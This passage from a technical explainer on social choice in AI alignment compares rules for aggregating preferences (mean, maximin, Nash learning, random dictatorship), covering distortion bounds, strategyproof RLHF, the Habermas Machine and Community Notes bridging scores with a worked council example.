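Q has the highest average, and R is best for whichever group does worse. P wins a vote against either of the others because cyclists prefer it and outnumber drivers. P also has the highest Borda count (0.6, versus 0.5 for R and 0.4 for Q). The results differ only because of the rules, since each rule uses the same predictions.

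### The mean

The simplest rule scores each response by its average predicted reward:

score(y) = Σ w_g r_g(y),

where r_g(y) is the value of the response to group g and w_g is the group's share of the population. Choosing Q over P gives drivers an extra 1 and costs cyclists 0.55. Q wins because 0.4 × 1 is more than 0.6 × 0.55.

This calculation assumes that a gain of 1 means the same for a driver as for a cyclist. If the drivers' values were all 20% smaller, Q's average would fall to 0.59 and P would win. Comparisons don't provide a common unit, because in the Bradley–Terry model the scale of each person's rewards depends on how consistently they choose. Suppose two people care equally about a choice, but one picks the better response 73% of the time and the other, who reads more carefully, picks it 95% of the time. Their fitted reward gaps between the two responses are 1 and 2.94, so the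 careful reader counts almost three times as much.

Shirali and colleagues nevertheless defend the mean. Comparisons determine each type of user's rewards only up to a constant, so a rule is well defined only if adding such constants can't change its ranking. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak technical conditions, a rule that scores a response using only that response's rewards passes this test only if it is a weighted sum of those rewards, possibly plus a constant. They consider equal weights the natural choice. But their proof assumes that all types turn rewards into choices by the same formula, which gives the rewards a common unit.

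A pooled reward model doesn't calculate this mean. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyses the case in which personal rewards are weighted sums of features and the differences between responses follow a bell curve. The pooled weights are then proportional to a weighted average of the raters' own weights. Each rater counts in proportion to their average p(1 − p), where p is their chance of choosing the first response, so raters who are less sure have more influence. Someone who splits 50–50 on every pair gets a factor of 0.25, and someone who splits 95–5 gets 0.0475.

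### The worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, chooses the policy π that maximises

the minimum over groups g of the average of r_g(y), with y drawn from π.

If the council must send everyone the same draft, this rule picks R. But a chatbot can vary its output. If it writes P 35% of the time and Q 65% of the time, both groups get an average of about 0.65, which is better for everyone than always writing R.

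Finding the worst-off group requires comparing levels of reward between groups, which taking the mean does not. Adding 0.1 to all the cyclists' values changes none of their predicted choices, but it raises the lower value for Q to 0.55 while R stays at 0.5, so Q wins. This is why Shirali and colleagues' result excludes the rule. Developers can fix the levels by convention, for example by setting the value of the starting model's average response to zero for everybody, but raters' comparisons can't show whether that is fair.

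The formula also doesn't depend on group sizes, so the council would still choose R if drivers were 1% of residents. If the rule is applied to individuals instead of groups, the minimum becomes sensitive to prediction errors. When a model predicts rewards for 1,000 people and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest error will typically be about −0.65, so the person who seems worst off may just be the one whose reward the model underestimated most. Using a few large clusters reduces this problem, but the rule then protects only the average member of each cluster.

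A developer can also choose something between the mean and the minimum. Park and colleagues derive a family of reward aggregation rules from six axioms of social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. One way to move between the two extremes is the score

−(1/c) ln Σ w_g e^(−c r_g(y)).

This approaches the mean when c is close to zero and the minimum when c is very large. In the council's case, Q scores higher than R until c reaches about 10, so the rule selects R only if it puts almost all the weight on the worst-off group.

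### Nash learning from human feedback

A third approach uses only votes between pairs of responses. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response, and the payoff to the first is the margin

M(x, y) = share who prefer x to y − share who prefer y to x.

The method looks for the policy π that maximises its average margin against the worst opponent π′:

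π = argmax over π of the minimum over π′ of the average of M(x, y), with x drawn from π and y from π′.

Both players have the same options, so the value of the game is zero. The winning policy therefore gets at least half the votes against any other policy. In practice, both players must also stay close to the starting model, and training uses a form of self-play.

P beats Q and R, so in the council's case the winning policy always writes P. When the votes form a cycle, no single response can win. Suppose A beats B by 60–40, B beats C by 60–40, and C beats A by 70–30. The policy should then write A 25% of the time, B 50% and C 25%, because no response gets more than half the votes against this mixture. Voting theorists call this rule maximal lotteries, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* points out that Nash learning generalises it.

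The method only counts who prefers what, so it doesn't have to compare one person's utility with another's. But it also ignores how much each person cares. The drivers get nothing from P, and the result would be the same if cyclists were only 51% of residents.

### Proportional and random choice

Another rule is to pick a rater at random and return that person's favourite response. Over many requests, the system would return P, the cyclists' favourite, 60% of the time and Q, the drivers' favourite, 40% of the time. Halpern and colleagues suggest choosing at random from a calibrated set of reward functions, which is similar. This rule needs even less information than Nash learning, since it uses only first choices.

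The random rule does badly when people have different favourites but share a good second choice. Suppose each of 100 people has a different favourite, worth 1 to that person and 0 to everyone else, and one common response is worth 0.95 to all of them. The rule never produces the common response, and each person's average utility is 0.01. The rule is also unsuitable for a single statement to every household, because the 60–40 split exists only before the draw, and afterwards all the residents receive the same winner's draft.

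The rules lead to these averages:

| Rule | Output | Cyclists get | Drivers get | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Q | 0.45 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Worst-off, one draft for all | R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Worst-off, output can vary | P 35%, Q 65% | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Borda count or Nash learning | P | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Random rater's favourite | P 60%, Q 40% | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

### How noise can reveal strength of preference

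These votes assume that people always choose the draft worth more to them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters' mistakes carry some information about how much they care. Suppose a rater with utilities u prefers x to y with probability σ(b · [u(x) − u(y)]). The number b is called the Bradley–Terry temperature, although a higher value means less noise. The council's results would then be:

| b | Drivers who pick Q over P | Residents who pick P over Q | Highest Borda count | Nash learning |
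|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% | Q | Q |
| 2.5 | 92% | 51% | Q | P |
| 4.6 | 99% | 56% | P | P |
| No noise | 100% | 60% | P | P |

When raters' choices are very noisy (small b), both rules choose Q, the draft with the highest average utility. The logistic curve is almost straight near its midpoint, so a rater's chance of choosing x over y is about 1/2 + (b/4)[u(x) − u(y)]. Averaging this over raters gives a vote share that rises with the average utility gap. As b grows, the curve flattens at the ends, so strong preferences count for less than they should. Nash learning switches to P when b passes about 2.1, and the Borda count does so at about 3.

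### Distortion

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much average utility this flattening can cost. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that every rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same b. A method's distortion is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

best achievable average utility / average utility of the method's policy,

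in the limit of unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy.

No method can achieve this if each rater supplies only one comparison. Suppose b is 4.6 and there are a hundred responses. About 19% of raters value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every pair of responses then splits almost exactly 50–50. A method that sees only these votes can't tell A from the other 99, although A's average utility is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08. By making the majority's preference weaker still and adding more responses, Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

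D = (b/2) · (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b)),

which is close to b/2 when b is large.

Nash learning matches this limit. The proof replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. For any rater, the chance of choosing x over y is at most

1/2 + b[L · u(x) − ℓ · u(y)],

where L = 1/4 is the slope of the curve at its midpoint and ℓ = (σ(b) − 1/2)/b is its average slope from there to the largest possible gap. The Nash policy gets at least half the votes against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Averaging the bound over raters and responses therefore gives

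L · (average utility of the Nash policy) ≥ ℓ · (average utility of the best policy).

The distortion is at most L/ℓ, which equals D. This argument also works when the policy must stay close to the starting model, because the best policy it is compared with is subject to the same limit.

If a rater would prefer a worthless response to a perfect one 1% of the time, b is ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, and D is 2.34. D would be 1.37 at 10% and 3.46 at 0.1%. The Borda count has a weaker guarantee because its proof has to use the straight-line bound twice. The Borda count's distortion is at most D², or about 5.5 when b is 4.6, and for large b it is at least about b.

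Standard RLHF can do much worse once the policy has to stay close to the starting model. In an example from Gölz and colleagues with three responses and b at 4.6, 96% of raters value A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 4% value only B, at 1. A and B each make up only 0.5% of the sampled responses, so almost all the comparisons in the data involve C. A beats C 4.6% of the time and B beats C 4.9% of the time, so the reward model scores B slightly above A. Raters would choose A over B about 70% of the time, but the data contain very few comparisons between them.

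Now suppose the starting model almost never writes C and splits its output evenly between A and B. The limit on drift allows the model to switch entirely to A or B, but not to write C often enough to matter. RLHF switches to B, whose average utility of 0.04 is lower than A's 0.21 by a factor of about five. In a similar example with b at 10, the factor is about 500, and the distortion grows exponentially with b. If developers choose which pairs to compare instead of drawing each response independently, the distortion has no upper limit for any value of b. DPO has the same problem because it is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

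The same result applies to rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to its users' votes. Gölz and colleagues warn that it samples new and highly ranked models more often than others, and that such uneven sampling can distort a ranking. They don't measure whether this has made the leaderboard misleading.

### What the worst cases mean in practice

The exponential example needs a large mismatch, with data full of a response that the starting model almost never writes. Developers would avoid this mismatch by having the starting model write the responses that raters compare. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can get in that case, and know only that it can still reach roughly b. The example with a factor of 500 also needs a rater who would confuse the best and worst responses only once in about 22,000 comparisons.

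A worst case doesn't show how often real populations come close to it. In the council's example, Nash learning gets an average of 0.60 when the best possible is 0.67, a ratio of only 1.12. In Shirali and colleagues' simulation with three types of user, pooling also did little harm. The results for RLHF are a reason for developers to check how they sample comparisons, but not evidence that deployed chatbots deliver only a fifth of the utility they could.

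A guarantee of 2.34 also isn't very reassuring, since a policy can meet it while delivering just 43% of the best average. Distortion also depends on what counts as zero utility. If every response were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, no method could have a distortion above 2. The analysis considers one prompt at a time and assumes that the policy can produce any mixture of responses, so it leaves out the errors a reward model makes when it generalises to new prompts.

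Average utility can be high even when one group does very badly. The drivers get a utility of 0 from P, though they could have had 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that Nash learning's guarantee covers the population as a whole but not its subgroups. A chatbot that knows about its users, for example from their custom instructions, can use different mixtures of responses for different groups, and the paper examines whether every group can then have the same guarantee with a modest penalty. This wouldn't help the council, which has only one statement to send.

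### Unanimity, majorities and cycles

Another way to judge a rule is to list properties it should have and check whether it has them. Ge and colleagues call their version linear social choice, because the raters' rankings and the combined ranking must all come from weighted sums of the same features. As described earlier, a Bradley–Terry fit under this restriction can contradict a unanimous preference, and it can fail to produce a ranking that agrees with every majority even when one exists.

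According to *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026), Ge and colleagues found a linear rule based on Copeland's rule that avoids both failures. Copeland's rule ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Counting contests is practical for a short list of responses but harder for every response a language model could write. The reweighted Bradley–Terry loss in Hollender and Kraiczy's *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) is closer to ordinary reward-model training.

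*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* takes it as obvious that a ranking should respect both unanimous and majority preferences. Respect for unanimity is hard to dispute, but following the majority in the council's case, with no noise in the votes, would give the ranking P, R, Q, which puts Q last even though it has the highest average utility. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the council thinks the drivers' strong preference should count for more than the cyclists' weaker one.

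Dai and Fleisig adapt such requirements to a reward model that must score responses it has never seen. In their version of unanimity, if every rater in the population values a more than b by at least a set margin, the model must score a higher by that margin too. This requirement ignores trivial preferences and covers new responses and new raters. They also define a version of Condorcet consistency, which requires an option to come first if it wins every majority contest. But their formula uses the average gap in reward instead of the majority's choice, so in the council's case it would favour Q, although P is the Condorcet winner.

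Cycles create a different difficulty because no ranking can agree with the majority on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* examines how cycles interact with the features a reward model learns. "Representation" in the title refers to these features, not to how well a system represents its raters. Suppose response A is brief, B is friendly, and C is both. Raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one.

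A model that detects only brevity must give A and C the same score, so it predicts a 50–50 split when the real split is 67–33. A model that detects both features can give all three responses different scores, but no set of scores can match a cycle. The best it can do is give all three the same score. The extra feature lets the model detect the disagreement but doesn't help it predict the votes.

The paper proves that a reward model's excess loss, or how far it falls short of a perfect predictor of the votes, is the sum of two parts. One comes from responses that the features don't distinguish, and the other from votes that no single score can match. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second. In experiments with simulated preferences and with ratings of jokes and types of sushi, the total was often lowest with a moderate number of features.

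The increase in the experiments presumably comes from imperfect fitting or from limits on the scores the model could use. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, extra features could never make the total worse, because the model could ignore them.

When each person's preferences are consistent, a cycle can arise only from combining their votes. A developer can avoid cycles by fitting a reward to each person and averaging the rewards, which gives each response a single number. This requires data that identify the raters and a common unit for their rewards. Nash learning needs neither, but when there is a cycle it has to randomize among responses. If a developer has only anonymous votes and they form a cycle, any single consistent score will contradict some of the majorities.

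### Why raters may exaggerate

A rater who knows how the developer will combine the answers can sometimes gain by giving false ones. This can happen under several of the rules in the council's example:

| Rule | Honest result | False report | New result | Gain to those who lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Q | Cyclists say Q is worth 0 to them | P | 0.45 to 1 |
| Worst-off, one draft for all | R | Drivers say R is worth 0 to them | Q | 0.5 to 1 |
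| Borda count | P | Drivers say they prefer R to Q | R | 0 to 0.5 |

The drivers can't change the result under Nash learning, because the cyclists' votes alone decide every contest involving P. Lying doesn't help under the random rule either, since it would only replace a group's favourite with something the group likes less.

Raters who only compare responses can exaggerate too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a rater honestly prefers short answers 80% of the time, the fitted reward gap between short and long answers is 1.39. Choosing the short answer 99.9% of the time raises the gap to 6.9. A rater can also pretend to dislike something. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that can be applied to two raters, one who cares only about brevity and one who cares only about detail. One response scores 0.5 on both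 qualities, and the other scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on detail. If both raters answer honestly, the first response has the higher total, 1 to 0.75. If the rater who cares about brevity votes as though detail were a fault, the second response wins and that rater's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that when a policy is chosen to maximise the average reward, a single dishonest rater can make it almost arbitrarily bad. For example, suppose raters can express rewards of up to 10, and ten of them value answer A at 0.9 each. An eleventh values only answer B, at 0.01. B also rhymes, but none of the raters value that. If the eleventh rater votes as though the rhyme were worth 10, B wins by 10 to 9 and the other ten raters get no reward. This works only because the honest raters use a small part of the allowed range. Rescaling everybody's rewards to the same spread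 would prevent it, but would also hide real differences in how much people care.

Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting less of a concern in RLHF than in elections, because there are so many possible responses and the result is a scoring rule instead of a single winner. They think bad incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases are perhaps more common problems. Kleine Buening and colleagues take the risk more seriously, and worry that raters could systematically misreport their preferences to promote a political narrative. Neither paper measures how often raters do this. A paid annotator who will never use the chatbot has little reason to misreport, but the residents in the council's example would have a clear motive.

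### Strategyproof training

A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by answering dishonestly, whatever the other raters do. Park and colleagues achieve this by asking raters to report how strongly they favour each answer and imposing costs that make honesty each rater's best choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many settings.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without payments or further assumptions, no strategyproof method for k raters can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average utility. Their proof uses Allan Gibbard's 1978 theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must be a random mixture of rules that each either follow one particular voter or consider only two fixed options. Picking a random rater's favourite is such a mixture, and it can do very badly, as in the example of 100 people with a shared second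 choice. For the council, though, the random rule gets 94% of the best average, so the limit is a poor guide to ordinary cases.

To escape the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and settle for approximate strategyproofness. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate list of feature weights to each rater's comparisons.
2. Put a margin of error around each list.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights, allowing every value within the margins.
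4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest when these medians take their least favourable values.

The median protects against exaggeration. If three raters put weights of 1, 2 and 9 on brevity, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the third rater claims 90. The mean would rise from 4 to 31.

The extra assumption is that a policy can vary each feature independently. The best policy then pushes each feature as far as possible in the direction of its median weight, so in effect the raters hold a separate majority vote on every feature. Language models don't have this much freedom, since a more detailed answer is usually less brief. When features are linked like this, the proof no longer shows that honesty is best.

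Some incentive to lie remains because the system has to estimate the weights. A rater who slightly favours brevity might exaggerate so the system doesn't conclude that they prefer longer answers. With d features and n comparisons per rater, the gain from lying is at most proportional to √(d/n), multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the comparisons cover the policies the system could choose. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons.

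The bound on the loss of average utility has two parts. The first is proportional to √(d/k) and shrinks as more raters take part. The second is proportional to k√(d/n) and grows with the number of raters, so if that number doubles, each rater must provide four times as many comparisons to keep this part the same. The bound gives no useful guarantee for a system that has ten comparisons from each of a thousand people, although the actual loss could be smaller than the bound.

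Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their method approaches the best average policy as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. This holds only if the median weight is close to the mean, as it would be if raters' weights were spread symmetrically. In the Pell Grant example, the mean gain from mentioning the grant is 1.2, but the median is −1, so the method would leave out the grant no matter how many students took part. The median treats a student who exaggerates the same as one who really has that much to gain.

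## Ranking group statements by predicted agreement

The council in the earlier example had three drafts to choose from. A language model can write dozens in seconds, far more than residents would want to read, and a personalised predictor can estimate how each resident would react to each draft. Together they can produce a single statement for a whole group.

### Predicting agreement from a written opinion

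The approach goes back to Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. They asked groups of four or five people in the UK to write short opinions on political questions. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, generated 16 candidate statements from a group's opinions. A reward model then estimated how much each member would agree with each candidate.

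This reward model learns about a person from a paragraph they have written instead of from their past choices. It takes the question q, one member's opinion o_i and a statement s, and returns a score r(q, o_i, s). For training, each participant rated six statements on a seven-point scale. The researchers turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons and trained the model to predict which statement the person had rated higher. The system then picks the candidate with the highest average score,

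(1/n) Σ r(q, o_i, s),

where the sum runs over the n members. This is best-of-n selection, with the group's average predicted agreement as the score.

Averaging members' scores requires the scores to be comparable, which Bakker and colleagues assume for simplicity. They also tried rules that favour the least satisfied member, but found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement. The sixteen drafts came from the same model and may have been too alike for the choice of rule to matter.

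Participants preferred the selected statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time. Most of the improvement seems to have come from training Chinchilla on statements that earlier participants had rated highly. In a regression on agreement ratings, this training had an effect of 0.40, and selection by predicted agreement added only 0.12.

To test whether the statements reflected the group or would have pleased anyone, the researchers left out some members' opinions without telling them. These members rated their agreement with the statements about half a point lower than the others did on the seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same.

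A group statement can include some of a participant's reasons without adopting their position. In one example, a participant wanted lower speed limits to reduce pollution and deaths, while two others were mostly content with the current limits. The system wrote that the current limits were appropriate and that there should be more education about fuel use and pollution. Bakker and colleagues warn that somebody could present such a statement as the group's unanimous view.

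### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, added real votes and a round of criticism. They named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. A group of about five people spends 15 minutes on each question:

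1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla writes 16 candidate statements.
3. A smaller reward model predicts how each member would rank them.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that elects any candidate that beats all the others head to head. Near-identical drafts can't split the vote under this rule. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
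5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement. The system writes new candidates using the critiques, and the predicted and real votes take place again.
7. The members choose between the first statement and the revised one.

Like Nash learning, the Schulze method doesn't take into account how strongly people feel, so a group of three cyclists and two drivers would get draft P, the cyclists' favourite. The drivers could change this mainly through their critiques. In a group this evenly divided, a prediction error could also change the outcome. If the reward model wrongly predicted that one cyclist would rank the drafts as a driver would, Q would win the simulated vote.

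The team's 2026 follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, reports that the simulated election contributed more to the statements' popularity than any other part of the system. By contrast, selection had a small effect in Bakker and colleagues' experiment, although the later system used a different voting rule and a reward model trained on new data.

### Comparison with human mediators

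The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, most recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for each statement their group liked best. The groups preferred the Habermas Machine's statement 56% of the time.

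That is a modest lead over people who weren't professional mediators. Neither side's statements went through a round of criticism, so the comparison doesn't cover the full procedure. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. Speed may be the larger practical advantage, since the system needs seconds and the mediators needed several minutes.

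The critiques improved the statements. In the main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the first one 64–68% of the time. People might favour a later version simply because they have put work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which 245 participants wrote critiques, then ranked statements generated with and without those critiques. The statements generated with the critiques ranked higher.

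### Division and minority views

Tessler and colleagues measured division by asking participants before and after the discussion whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". Their index is the gap between the percentages on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The index rose by about 8 points on average. When one person in a three-to-two group moves from the minority to the majority, the index rises by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five groups.

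Reading other people's opinions alone did not have this effect. In a separate experiment, 372 participants rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and the index didn't change. But opinions also converged in rounds where a group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than something specific to the AI system.

As opinions converged, the initial majority grew more often (29–32% of rounds) than the minority (20–26%). To measure how much the statements favoured the majority, the researchers used a language model to place each opinion and statement on a line between "disagree" and "agree". They then expressed each statement's position as a weighted average of the members' positions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36.

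These weights suggest that the system didn't just write what the majority wanted, but the measurement is rough. The positions of people's opinions on this line correlated at only 0.64 with their reported stances. A statement can also move towards the minority's position without including the point its members care about most.

The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to be representative of the UK population, who discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Agreement within groups rose as before, and there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups on five of the questions. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change.

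A shared shift like this could come from better arguments or from a slant in the language model. Tessler and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the slant of a group's statements and the direction in which its members' views moved. The estimated link was positive (p = 0.15), so the result doesn't rule out some influence. The assembly also had no expert testimony or fact-finding phase, and the system does not check facts, so its statements may repeat participants' factual errors.

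All of these results come from the team that built the system. They do not show whether people would write equally sincere opinions if the statement were going to affect a real policy, a question the follow-up essay raises.

### Applying a fairness rule during writing

In both systems, the language model writes the drafts before any voting rule applies, so the rule can only choose among those drafts. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* acknowledges that the Habermas Machine had no special mechanism to make its candidates diverse or representative. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) instead applies a fairness rule to each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model adds at each step.

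Their method represents each member by a language model prompted with that member's opinion. If p_i is the probability that member i's model gives to a token, the method looks for the statement with the highest value of

min over members i of Σ ln p_i(token | text so far),

where the sum runs over the statement's tokens. Suppose the next word could be "ban", with a probability of 0.5 under a cyclist's model and 0.01 under a driver's, or "limit", with 0.2 and 0.1. If the text so far is equally likely under both models, the method prefers "limit", because its lower probability is higher. The number of possible statements is too large to check them all, so one version, beam search, keeps a few of the best unfinished statements at each step and extends those.

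Blair and Larson also analyse a system that chooses its statement at random. They set the probabilities to maximise the product of the members' expected utilities. This guarantees that the result is in the "core", meaning that no subgroup could use its proportional share of the probability to make some of its members better off and none worse off. With three cyclists, two drivers and the council's drafts, the rule would return P 27% of the time and Q 73%. Always returning P would not be in the core, because the drivers are entitled to 40% of the probability and could assign it to Q.

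The actual method, however, defines a member's utility as the probability of the statement under that member's model. The guarantee therefore depends on how well these probabilities reflect what people think.

Blair and Larson tested this link with data from 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five other statements from 1 to 5. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to calculate how likely each statement was as a paraphrase of the person's opinion. The correlation between likelihoods and ratings rose as the model received more of the opinion, from the last quarter of the text to all of it. Even with the full text, the researchers describe the correlation as "somewhat low". Likelihood also depends on wording, so a statement that a person agrees with can get a low likelihood because its phrasing is unusual.

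Blair and Larson found that beam search did much better than the Habermas Machine on three questions from that project, but this comparison is weakened by its measure, the statement's likelihood under the worst-served member's model, which is almost exactly what the search optimises. In a further test, GPT-4.1 ranked statements from six methods on behalf of each member, and Blair and Larson recorded the worst rank each method received. The average worst rank was 5.07 for beam search, slightly better than 5.40 for a prompted version of the Habermas Machine. Writing 50 complete drafts and choosing the one with the highest likelihood for the worst-served member did better than either, at 3.33. Controlling every token therefore showed no advantage over writing more drafts, and no human participants rated any of these statements.

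### Endorsement, deliberation and consent

A model can correctly predict that people would endorse a statement they have neither deliberated about nor consented to. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the Habermas Machine infers people's preferences between candidate statements instead of asking for them directly. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection to the goal of consensus. On Volpe's reading, Habermas doesn't think deliberation should be structured to produce consensus, so a system that optimises for it may conflict with the theory that inspired the system. The same paper treats endorsement as an insufficient measure of deliberation, because people must also be able to trace and contest how a system represents their contributions.

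The Habermas Machine's developers reply in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* that they intend the statements as proposals that people can criticise, revise, approve or reject, not as binding policies. They also argue that people can accept a statement as common ground for further discussion without personally believing it.

The reply convincingly defends the procedure tested in the experiments. Group members ranked the statements themselves, and their critiques changed the text. But the predictions still determine what reaches the vote, since people see only one of every 16 drafts. The essay notes that language models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, and those people would then be voting on a shortlist based partly on wrong predictions. It suggests letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. The experiments also gave participants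 no way to vote for the group to issue no statement, though they could give every statement a low rating.

The reply is weaker on deliberation, because the members never speak to each other. Privacy may make people more candid, but the essay accepts that they lose opportunities to build trust and empathy. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support these human and relational parts of democratic participation. AI facilitation may also discourage some people from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) cites a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, although the survey didn't test their reactions to AI-written statements.

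Larger groups make it harder to keep people involved. The essay proposes dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, then merging the statements in two further stages. Residents could check their own table's statement but would find it harder to judge whether the final one was faithful to everybody. The essay also warns that maximising endorsement in a large group could produce short, bland statements.

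*Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators save work for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate for them. If the representatives also vote on and criticise the drafts, the developers' reply no longer applies, because it depends on people voting and criticising themselves. Human votes also provide some protection against manipulation. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) simulates participants who word their opinions to make the language model amplify one view or suppress another. People who read the resulting statement can still vote against it, whereas a representative built on a similar model might be open to the same manipulation.

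## Community Notes and rewards for agreement across opposed groups

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, looks for agreement among everyone who volunteers to rate, while the Habermas Machine works with about five people at a time. Contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Each rating is linked to the rater's pseudonym, so an algorithm can learn who usually disagrees with whom. X publishes the ratings and the scoring code. It started the system as a pilot in January 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since adopted similar ones.

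### The bridging score

Contributors rate a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the algorithm counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. The core of the algorithm, as Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe it, predicts the rating that rater u gives note n:

r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Every prediction starts from the global mean, μ. The rater intercept, i_u, is high for people who call most notes helpful, so their praise counts for less. The rater factor, f_u, places each rater on a scale of opinion, and the note factor, f_n, measures how strongly the note appeals to one end of that scale. The note intercept, i_n, is the part of a note's popularity that the other terms don't explain, and X uses it as the note's bridging score.

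The algorithm fits all of these numbers to the ratings together, without being told who is left-wing or right-wing. The factor therefore describes whichever division best accounts for the disagreement. On X, this division is mainly political. Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that negative factors go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive factors with right-leaning ones.

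Suppose the global mean is 0.5, all rater intercepts are zero, and raters belong to two camps with factors of +1 and −1. The first camp rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0. The formula then gives two equations:

0.5 + i_n + f_n = 1 and 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0.

The solution is i_n = 0 and f_n = 0.5. The equations don't depend on how many people are in each camp, so the bridging score is still 0 if the first camp makes up 90% of the raters and the note's average rating is 0.9. If both camps rate another note 0.8, its intercept is 0.3 and its factor is 0, so it has a higher bridging score than the first note despite its lower average rating.

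In this example, the bridging score is the midpoint of the two camps' average ratings, minus 0.5. It counts each camp equally but doesn't specifically protect the less satisfied one, so a note that one camp rates 1 and the other 0.6 also scores 0.3. If the values in the council's example were ratings, draft Q would score 0.225, and P, which is worth nothing to drivers, would tie with R at zero.

X's usual threshold, a score of about 0.4, makes the rule stricter. In this example, the two camps' averages must add up to at least 1.8. Since no rating can exceed 1, each camp's average must be at least 0.8.

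### What regularisation changes

The algorithm also penalises large values, which pulls a note's intercept towards zero. Li and Bakker explain that this penalty stays the same however many ratings a note has, while the influence of the data grows with every rating. Notes with few ratings therefore get scores that are too low.

The table below shows the effect of an invented penalty that adds 5 × i_n² + f_n² to the sum of squared errors. The penalty is heavier on the intercept, i_n, so the fit tends to explain approval by the raters' viewpoints where possible. In the table's examples where both camps rated a note and agree, the camps are the same size.

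| Ratings | Average rating | Score without a penalty | Score with 10 ratings | Score with 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One camp, 90% of raters, gives 1; the other gives 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Both camps give 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Both camps give 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| One camp gives 1; nobody in the other has rated the note | 1 | Undetermined | 0.08 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the ratings are equally consistent with a note that everybody would like and one that only one camp would like. The penalty leads the model to attribute most of the approval to partisanship, so more praise from the same camp barely raises the note's score. In the third row, the note has unanimous support but would need 20 ratings to reach 0.4.

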